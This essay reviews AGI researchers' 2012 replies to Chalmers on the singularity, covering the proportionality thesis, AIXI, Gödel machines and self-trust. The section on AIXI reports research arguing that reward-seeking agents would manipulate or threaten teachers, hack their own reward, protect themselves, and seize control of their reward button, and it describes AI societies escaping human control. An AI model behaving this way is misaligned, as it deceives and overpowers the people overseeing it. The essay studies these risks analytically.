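# AGI researchers' replies to David Chalmers on the singularity: Hutter, Schmidhuber and Goertzel in the Journal of Consciousness Studies, 2012

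## What did Chalmers argue, and who answered him?

The technological singularity, also called the intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical event in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a better one, and the process repeats until the latest machine is far more intelligent than any human. Some writers also use "singularity" for any technological change too fast to foresee, but the philosophical debate is about the narrower meaning.

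The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case in 1965, in a single paragraph. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

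Academics had mostly ignored the idea of a singularity, which people discussed on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. David Chalmers (2010), a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, gave it a careful philosophical treatment in *The Singularity*, an article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal followed up in 2012 with 26 commentaries and a reply. Three of the commentators, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ben Goertzel, were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose general intelligence matches or exceeds a human's.

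### The argument

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Only outward behaviour counts as intelligence here, so the argument does not have to wait for an answer on whether machines are conscious. It runs:

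1. Before long, absent defeaters, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso about defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. He was deliberately cautious about timing, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it better than even odds of arriving by 2100.

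A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It might be a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, or a decision not to go ahead. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would only be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, might not want more intelligent successors. But he was unsure that prevention could last. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, they mostly thought the US government would not try to prevent a singularity, since holding back would only help a foreign power get there first.

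Two arguments support the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would be AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, made the evolutionary argument secondary after two commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Any creature able to wonder about this would live on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets were.

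The second premise depends on extendible methods, which are ways of producing intelligence that are easy to improve. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution usually leave room for improvement, so if one of them reached the human level, it would probably soon pass it. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

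The first two premises now look less bold than they did. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and expect these systems to automate most AI research and development within a few years. That leaves the third premise, which contains Good's original idea.

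### From AI+ to AI++

The first AI+ system exceeds its creator in intelligence by some amount, δ. Chalmers stipulates that each later system is the work of the one before it and exceeds it by at least δ. If each system creates the next, and enough steps of δ add up to superintelligence (AI++), then AI++ follows by mathematical induction.

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) objected that this argument is invalid, because a series can increase forever and still approach a limit. Suppose the first designer has an intelligence of 1 and the successive gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first three machines then score 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. After n steps the gains add up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always less than 1. Each machine is therefore more intelligent than the last, but none ever reaches 2, so there is no explosion.

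Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked δ, the fixed minimum gain from one machine to the next. In the example δ is 1/2, so AI₂ would have to score at least 2. The machine that scores 1.75 does not qualify, so the sequence stops at AI₁. With a fixed minimum gain there is no such ceiling. If each machine is at least 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations produce at least a hundredfold increase.

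This is logically correct, but it achieves less than it might seem to. McDermott's series no longer shows that the premises could be true and the conclusion false, but it still describes a world in which one of the premises is false, because some AIₙ cannot produce an AIₙ₊₁. Whether we live in that world depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this thesis, and his example is close to McDermott's. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even compounded forever, those gains would raise intelligence only about 21% above the starting point.

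The thesis can be stated without the word "intelligence". Let G be any measurable capacity, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. Chalmers needs G′ to rise at least in proportion to G, and people to be able to build something with more G than they have. The proportional rise has to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. The choice of scale matters, because a fixed minimum gain can hold on one scale and fail on another. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on rise in equal steps, but the steps between their logarithms shrink towards zero.

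Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with the example of Alan Turing. He says Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Because training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The weak point is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the brain would probably bring diminishing returns anyway. Designing machines may be different, but anyone defending the thesis has to show that it is.

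Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, and suspected that the success of the whole argument might depend on it. One commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, did touch on it. According to guest editor Uziel Awret's *Introduction* to the first set of commentaries (2012), Aleksander argued that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. A sustained attack on the thesis did not appear for another twelve years.

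### Later work on the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing computers.

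Thorstad adds evidence that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, and they made up for it with far more money and people. Bottlenecks are a further problem, because if one-tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

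The objection to the Turing example seems to me decisive as far as it goes: one favourable case cannot carry a general law. The evidence on research productivity is less conclusive, because an intelligence explosion would also multiply the researchers. Each improvement in AI software lets the same computers do more research, and the extra labour might outrun the growing difficulty. The question is then which of the two grows faster, and economists have a standard equation for it. Chan and colleagues write the rate of software progress as

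dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra labour buys more progress. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Everything then depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer.

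With r below 1, software in this equation still improves without limit, but more and more slowly, so a low r would not produce McDermott's ceiling. It would, however, undermine the words "soon after" in the third premise, and with them the expectation of an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood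 driver of AI progress* (2026), some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which makes an explosion more likely, but they also ignored innovations that help only with more computing power, which makes it less likely.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 drop the assumption that AI already does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it might not if returns diminish or a necessary input runs short. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. For recent models they put the gain at roughly 9% per point, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 points of the index.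 The engineers probably overestimated the speed-up, which would put the true figure further below 15%, but the gain per point has been rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that a single number for software quality combines. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. One can't replace the other, because no number of first-year students can do the work of one outstanding researcher. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on both to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins on each, and the acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing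 power for training or experiments could still prevent the acceleration.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the 9% describes how much AI helps research now, while the other estimates concern what would happen as automation goes further. Together they leave the proportionality thesis about as likely to be true as false over the range that matters. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, and so is Thorstad's remark that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, also defends a weaker version of the hypothesis, which it argues is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support.

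### The symposium

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness. At a party at the end of the conference, he and Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue of the Journal of Consciousness Studies. They set out to collect responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, biologists and others, and received enough to fill two double issues in 2012.

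Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the authors, with the rest from fields ranging from economics to psychiatry. He sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity. About four were wholeheartedly in favour, meaning that they treated it as likely. Eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were completely sceptical. This count of 25 omits Richard Brown's article, which is about consciousness. Only three of the seven completely sceptical articles engaged with the numbered argument in detail.

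All three AGI researchers responded favorably to Chalmers, but they wrote about different things. Hutter, who had earlier given a mathematical definition of the most intelligent possible agent, was one of the four wholehearted supporters. He wrote about what an intelligence explosion would be like and whether intelligence has an upper bound. Schmidhuber, another of the four, argued that his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, already provided the theory. Chalmers put Goertzel among the sympathetic eleven and grouped his article with those on how to handle a singularity, since it proposed an "AI Nanny" that would hold back more powerful systems until people understood the risks better.

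## What would it mean for intelligence to explode? Marcus Hutter's answer

Chalmers designed his argument to work without a definition of intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012), a computer scientist at the Australian National University, agreed with nearly everything Chalmers wrote. But he thought that doing without a definition left out the most puzzling part. A society of software minds might become so fast and strange that outside observers see only noise, while its members notice nothing unusual because everything around them has sped up too. It would then be unclear who, if anyone, had seen intelligence explode. Hutter thought nobody could make progress on this question without first working out what intelligence is.

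### The speed argument

The most compelling case for a singularity, in Hutter's view, is an argument about speed. It goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Hutter quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Say that researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Once the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, each doubling also doubles how fast they work. The first doubling after AI reaches the human level takes two years. The researchers can then do two years' work in one, so the second doubling takes a year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

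2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter keeps the word "singularity" for this, an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. Chalmers' use is looser, since a rapid rise to AI++ is enough for him.

Hutter did not expect a literal infinity, because physics probably limits how much a given amount of matter can compute. But today's computers are so far below that limit that reaching it would look much like a singularity.

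The sum works only if every doubling needs the same two years of research, so diminishing returns could invalidate it. Chips also have to be manufactured, and factories do not speed up just because chip designers think faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about manufacturing in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its 14 authors. Growth of this kind is known as hyperbolic growth, and Hutter made it his default scenario in 2012. In the 2026 report, he and his colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and note that in finite systems something usually slows it long before infinity.

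### Who would notice?

Hutter divides observers into outsiders, who are ordinary biological people, and insiders, who are software minds living in a simulated world. What happens to the outsiders depends on where the extra computing power comes from.

In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, and life inside soon runs too fast for outsiders to follow. For a while they can record it and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind, until their equipment can't keep up and they can measure only bulk statistical properties. Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount, and an outsider who keeps adding hardware to their brain eventually becomes an insider. Hutter also argues from information theory that an efficient society would compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data look like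 random noise.

In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter. Outsiders compete with them for resources and lose. They can then only flee, until the expansion, limited only by the speed of light, catches up with them. Hutter thought that both kinds of explosion were already under way in 2012, since computers were becoming faster and more numerous. The outward kind now seems to be growing faster. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, while spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold.

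For the insiders, it matters how the computing power is used. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power is fixed, even with better algorithms. That conclusion now looks hasty. Algorithms have been getting about three times more efficient every year, and economists now model a software-driven explosion that needs no new hardware.

If extra computing power speeds up the whole simulated world evenly, nobody inside can tell. Simulated clocks run faster, but so do the thoughts of anyone looking at them. People inside could notice the change only by observing the physical world, which would seem to slow down and finally stop.

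If only one agent speeds up, it has longer to think between observations. Its decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to how much extra thinking can help when the information stays the same. If only its surroundings speed up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to process it. More speed can therefore lead to more intelligent decisions, but speed and intelligence are not the same thing. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a blunter version of this point from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

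The extra power might also go into adding more individuals. This would not make any single mind more intelligent, but it might make the society as a whole more intelligent, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. However, Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

So an explosion might have no witnesses. Insiders in an evenly accelerated world notice nothing, and outsiders lose track long before the end.

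Chalmers was more inclined to think that both groups would notice. Insiders would probably still have some processes running at the old speed to compare with, and better algorithms would change the quality of their thinking as well as its pace. Outsiders would probably feel some effects even of an inward explosion, and an outward one might involve brief contact "or alternatively, sudden death". He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process.

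Chalmers's argument is stronger here. Insiders would fail to notice the explosion only if everything around them accelerated equally and they couldn't see outside, but Hutter's insiders send designs to physical factories and wait for the chips. Unless the factories sped up as much as the insiders did, each delivery would seem to take longer than the last. The economist Robin Hanson, another commentator, wrote in *Hutter on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Hutter's response was the best apart from his own, though he "didn't learn much new" from it. He also doubted that outsiders would reach a sharp point where understanding became impossible.

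Chalmers granted that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if none of its ideas were better than the geniuses'. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, which seems feasible, and then stipulating which count as "intelligence".

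Genewein and colleagues have since stipulated that a superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Such a system may consist of millions of copies, and they find it hard to deny that billions of very fast human-level systems would qualify. On this definition, adding individuals could be enough to produce a superintelligence, a case Hutter doubted in 2012.

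### A number for intelligence

Hutter preferred a definition to a stipulation. He and Shane Legg had described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned the description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that picks its next action based on everything it has seen so far. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards, such as a board game or a stock market. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Simple environments therefore count for more, which is a form of Occam's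 razor.

Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 1 bit and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2 and 1/8. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one gets

(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.125 × 0.2) = 0.475

An agent that scores 0.5 on the easier problem and 1 on the harder one gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The first agent is more intelligent by this measure, although the second has a perfect score on the harder problem.

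The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Other agents do better in some environments, but none has a higher weighted total. Computers can only approximate AIXI, because running it exactly would require working out what every possible program does.

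### Is there a ceiling?

If AIXI has the highest possible score, then intelligence has an upper bound, and at face value this makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

Hutter explains the idea with games. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, the perfect strategy would be easy to learn, so faster computers would soon stop improving play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but the search would take far too long. Programs can keep getting closer to perfect chess without reaching it, and they can approach AIXI in the same way.

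Changing the scale can make a bounded intelligence score explode without making the machine any cleverer. If I is a score with a maximum of 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible for chess, where a gain of 0.001 means only slightly better play.

Chalmers' argument requires each machine to exceed its designer by at least δ, which cannot continue forever on a bounded scale. If δ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the series can have at most 100 steps. But Chalmers needs only enough steps to reach AI++, so whether the bound is a problem for his argument depends on how far humans are below the top of the scale.

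Hutter doubted that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence but could not rule it out. Behaviour that seems irrational often makes sense given the person's real goal, so people may already be better at achieving their goals than they look. On the other hand, people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and there is no good reason to think the progression stops with people. Chalmers likewise thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation allows. Hutter added that even a small remaining gap could matter, just as a split second can decide a race.

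Recent AI work in mathematics supports his doubt. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the breakdown of the equations of fluid flow (the forced Navier–Stokes problem), and others that wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least when many systems work together. Some of this success may come from how much computers can search, so it is unclear how much is due to intelligence and how much to speed.

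### The choice of reference machine

The distance to the top also depends on the choice of machine, which Hutter's article hardly discusses. K(μ) is the length of a program, and that length depends on the machine that runs the program, just as a text's length depends on its language. The choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

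Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments. If the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero forever, which they call going to hell. An AIXI with this machine therefore does nothing, unless it already expects so little reward that it has little to lose. It never learns that the punishment isn't real, because it would have to act to find out.

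An AIXI built on one machine can thus score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score very close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. In one example, AIXI copies a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would pick them for ordinary purposes, but there is no good definition of a natural machine. Defining it as one that translates easily into some standard machine would still require someone to choose the standard.

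In 2012 Hutter called the measure "unbiased" and "objective", but his own later proof shows that this was too strong. Υ may still put worms, dogs and people in the expected order on any machine people are likely to choose. But the ceiling argument depends on how far people are below AIXI, and that distance is undefined until someone picks the machine.

Hutter still uses the measure, and planned to present it in a talk at AIML (2025), a machine-learning institute in Adelaide. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of superintelligence on it, though they admit that the choice of machine may matter in practice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more can reduce this problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection, rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

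### Competition and cheap lives

Υ measures how well an agent achieves its goals, but Hutter also wanted to predict what those goals would be. People might try out many goals in the first systems, but he expected humans to lose control once AIs were building other AIs. Agents would use up whatever computing power existed, so it would always be scarce. Those that wanted more of it would tend to get more and to spread, until most of the society consisted of agents competing for resources. Hutter expected them to avoid open conflict where trade benefited them more. Competition would also make them more intelligent, so the society might end up with agents as close to AIXI as their computing power allowed.

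This requires a population of independent agents with different goals, which they pass on to their copies. Hutter accepts that it would not happen with a single mind, or under a world government with very tight control. Genewein and colleagues present his virtual society as one of three possibilities. Another is an enormous collective of similar agents that share what they learn and cooperate closely, so competition would have much less effect.

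Hutter also thought that life would be valued less. People value life partly because it is so laborious to replace, whereas a software mind with a backup from yesterday loses only a day when it dies. He expected governments to stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him could do the same research for almost nothing. He suggested that it may be "ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, slow-down, modify" or even kill AIs at will if they are abundant or have backups.

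This is a plausible forecast of how people will treat software minds, but it is weak as ethics, because how hard a life is to replace is different from what it is worth to whoever is living it. A backup makes death a smaller loss but doesn't prevent pain, and abundance alone justifies nothing. Hutter leaves open which values ought to survive, a question Schmidhuber also takes up.

### Would AIXI hack its own reward?

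If superintelligent agents come to resemble AIXI, mathematicians can study their behaviour in advance. Hutter provisionally suggests that AIXI would likely trust a teacher, improve itself, and manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He also asks whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system, and answers "Likely no", because doing so would kill it and it would collect little reward in the long run.

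Ring and Orseau had already argued the opposite in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which Hutter cites. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations before they reach it. An agent that learns from rewards would use the box to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. It need not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the maximum reward if there is no box. So using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

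Hutter's comparison with drugs fails because, as Ring and Orseau point out, this agent can still reason and receive information after it has changed its reward. They also considered an agent that can die, meaning that its surroundings can overwrite its code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It fixes its reward at the maximum and then protects itself, so the risk of death makes it careful but doesn't deter it from changing its reward.

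Hutter himself later argued that such agents would interfere with their rewards. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an agent that has to learn its goal can never tell the reward apart from what the reward stands for. If an operator presses a button whenever a robot has cleaned a room, everything the robot has seen fits equally well with the goal being clean rooms or button presses. If the goal is button presses, the robot should take control of the button.

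Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs a few assumptions. In a popular article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also accepts that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose, and develops versions of AIXI that pursue something other than reward.

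Hutter's guess was therefore probably wrong for AIXI, but the problem may not extend to every powerful agent. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analyses when agents have a reason to tamper with their rewards and how a different design can remove that reason. Ring and Orseau also examined an agent that seeks only knowledge. It would not keep using the delusion box, because observations it made up itself would teach it nothing about the world.

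## Were self-improving machines already within reach? Jürgen Schmidhuber's answer

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. He knew of Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine but noted that nobody had implemented one. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, replied in *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012) that a blueprint for universal AI already existed. In an interview from about the same time, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he was asked how likely it was that an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. He thought this was likely within a few decades, mainly because part of his own group's work "seems to be almost there".

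His evidence came partly from theorems about ideal programs and partly from neural networks that had recently won contests.

### How a Gödel machine works

The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that mathematical statements can refer to themselves and that some true ones have no proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) starts with an ordinary computer and a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one, while the other searches for proofs.

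The proof searcher works from a list of axioms. These describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the program's own code, including the searcher itself. They also state the utility function, for example the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, together with attempted proofs, until it has proved a statement of the form

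u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program)

where u is expected utility. The machine then runs the new program, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. The proof doesn't have to calculate either side, only show which is larger. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

This condition is stricter than it looks, because keeping the current program includes continuing to search for something better. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A rewrite that takes 10 hours and then doubles the rate would earn 1,980 points instead of 1,000. But if that rewrite also deletes the proof searcher, and another 100 hours of searching would turn up a way to quadruple the rate at once, waiting is worth 100 + (900 × 4) = 3,700 points. If its axioms are true,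 the machine can't prove that switching now is better, so it waits. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is the general result that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would have found later.

The machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be useful, or can't prove with the time and memory it has. This did not worry Schmidhuber, because he thought that people could not do much without a proof either. This is the weakest step in his case, because engineers rarely prove that a change to a program will help. They make the change and measure the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. Engineers can't prove beforehand whether the tool will help or cause confusion, because that depends on the language model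 that uses it, but they can easily test it.

### The fastest algorithm, plus a constant

Schmidhuber also wanted a guarantee for the period before the first rewrite. He suggested starting the machine with HSEARCH, an algorithm that Hutter (2002) had published in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Given an exact specification of a problem, HSEARCH searches all possible proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It uses 10% of its computing time for this search, another 10% to calculate the time limits, and the remaining 80% to run the program with the best limit so far.

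Hutter proved that the total time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

where t(x) is the time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, including the fastest, and s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, which is usually much smaller for large inputs. The constants d and c depend on the program but not on the input. Schmidhuber gives the first factor as just above 1. Hutter's 2002 proof gives 5, which he could reduce only to just above 4, but the difference is trivial beside c.

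The theorem is still remarkable. Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each, which takes about 2n³ steps by the textbook method. If there is a method that takes only about n² log n steps, and a proof that it works, HSEARCH will take at most about five times as many steps as that method on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered the method.

The problem is that c is very large, because it includes the time needed to search through proofs until the right one turns up. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so a proof of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, is one of roughly 10³⁰. Even at one step per candidate, a computer running 10¹² steps a second would need 10¹⁸ seconds to try them all. That is about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, and a real proof that a program is correct would be far longer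 than twelve characters. Schmidhuber himself wrote that such slowdowns are typically much greater than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

In the interview, Schmidhuber argued that the constant hardly matters, because "almost all imaginable problems" are big enough to make it negligible. That is true in the sense that there are infinitely many problems and only finitely many small ones. But c is negligible only if the fastest program needs far more than c steps. If c is 10³⁰, even the best possible program would need much longer than 30 billion years to solve such a problem, so nobody ever will. Schmidhuber conceded that many real-world problems are too small for the constant to be ignored, and joked that this was the only reason not to quit computer science.

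HSEARCH can't change itself, but a Gödel machine can replace HSEARCH with something faster, which might solve this problem. However, it has to find the first proof with its original searcher, and in Schmidhuber's design the time this takes also grows exponentially with the length of the program that generates the proof. So Schmidhuber had a blueprint, but only a builder with practically unlimited time could use it. It does little to refute Chalmers' remark that the right algorithms were missing.

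### Neural networks

The practical evidence was better. By 2011, neural networks trained on graphics processors had won contests in image and handwriting recognition. These networks learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. In the abstract of a 2012 book chapter, Schmidhuber added that the computing power a euro could buy was growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, which made neural networks increasingly feasible.

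Today's systems come from this work. Large language models are neural networks, and Zhang and colleagues trace their standard design, the transformer, to earlier research on recurrent networks and attention, including a 1990 paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard credited AI's recent success to a shift from logic to statistical learning. Schmidhuber was therefore right that AI was further along than most philosophers realised. But the Gödel machine, which he listed first in the interview among work that was almost there, contributed little to what followed.

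Chalmers replied that he lacked the expertise to assess the argument fully. He said that past experience suggested caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks, and that he was wary because the implementation of Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory. He asked for evidence that a version that could lead to an intelligence explosion was likely to be practically possible within, say, the next century. The request was reasonable and the deadline generous, but his reply dealt only with Gödel machines and did not address the neural networks, which were Schmidhuber's stronger evidence.

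### Can a machine trust its successor?

A year after the symposium, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found a problem that faster computers would not solve and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician M. H. Löb. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that Gödel machines face it too.

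Suppose a machine acts only on what it can prove, and is considering a successor that works in the same way. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance. The successor will do only what it has proved to be good, so the machine could conclude that its actions will be good if it could establish that whatever the successor proves is true. It can't establish this if both use the same axioms. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable here, then X is true" already proves X. A system that proved this for every X would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods.

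The simplest case is X = "0 = 1". A system is consistent exactly when it never proves this, and Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which a mathematician can assume from outside but the machine can't prove. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine can't prove that a rewrite is better than staying the same, because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged machine might approve any action at all, and that action might happen to be the best one.

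One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. A machine can start with a formal system that can prove a weaker one trustworthy, and that one can do the same for a still weaker one. In Fallenstein and Soares' example, such a machine can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop.

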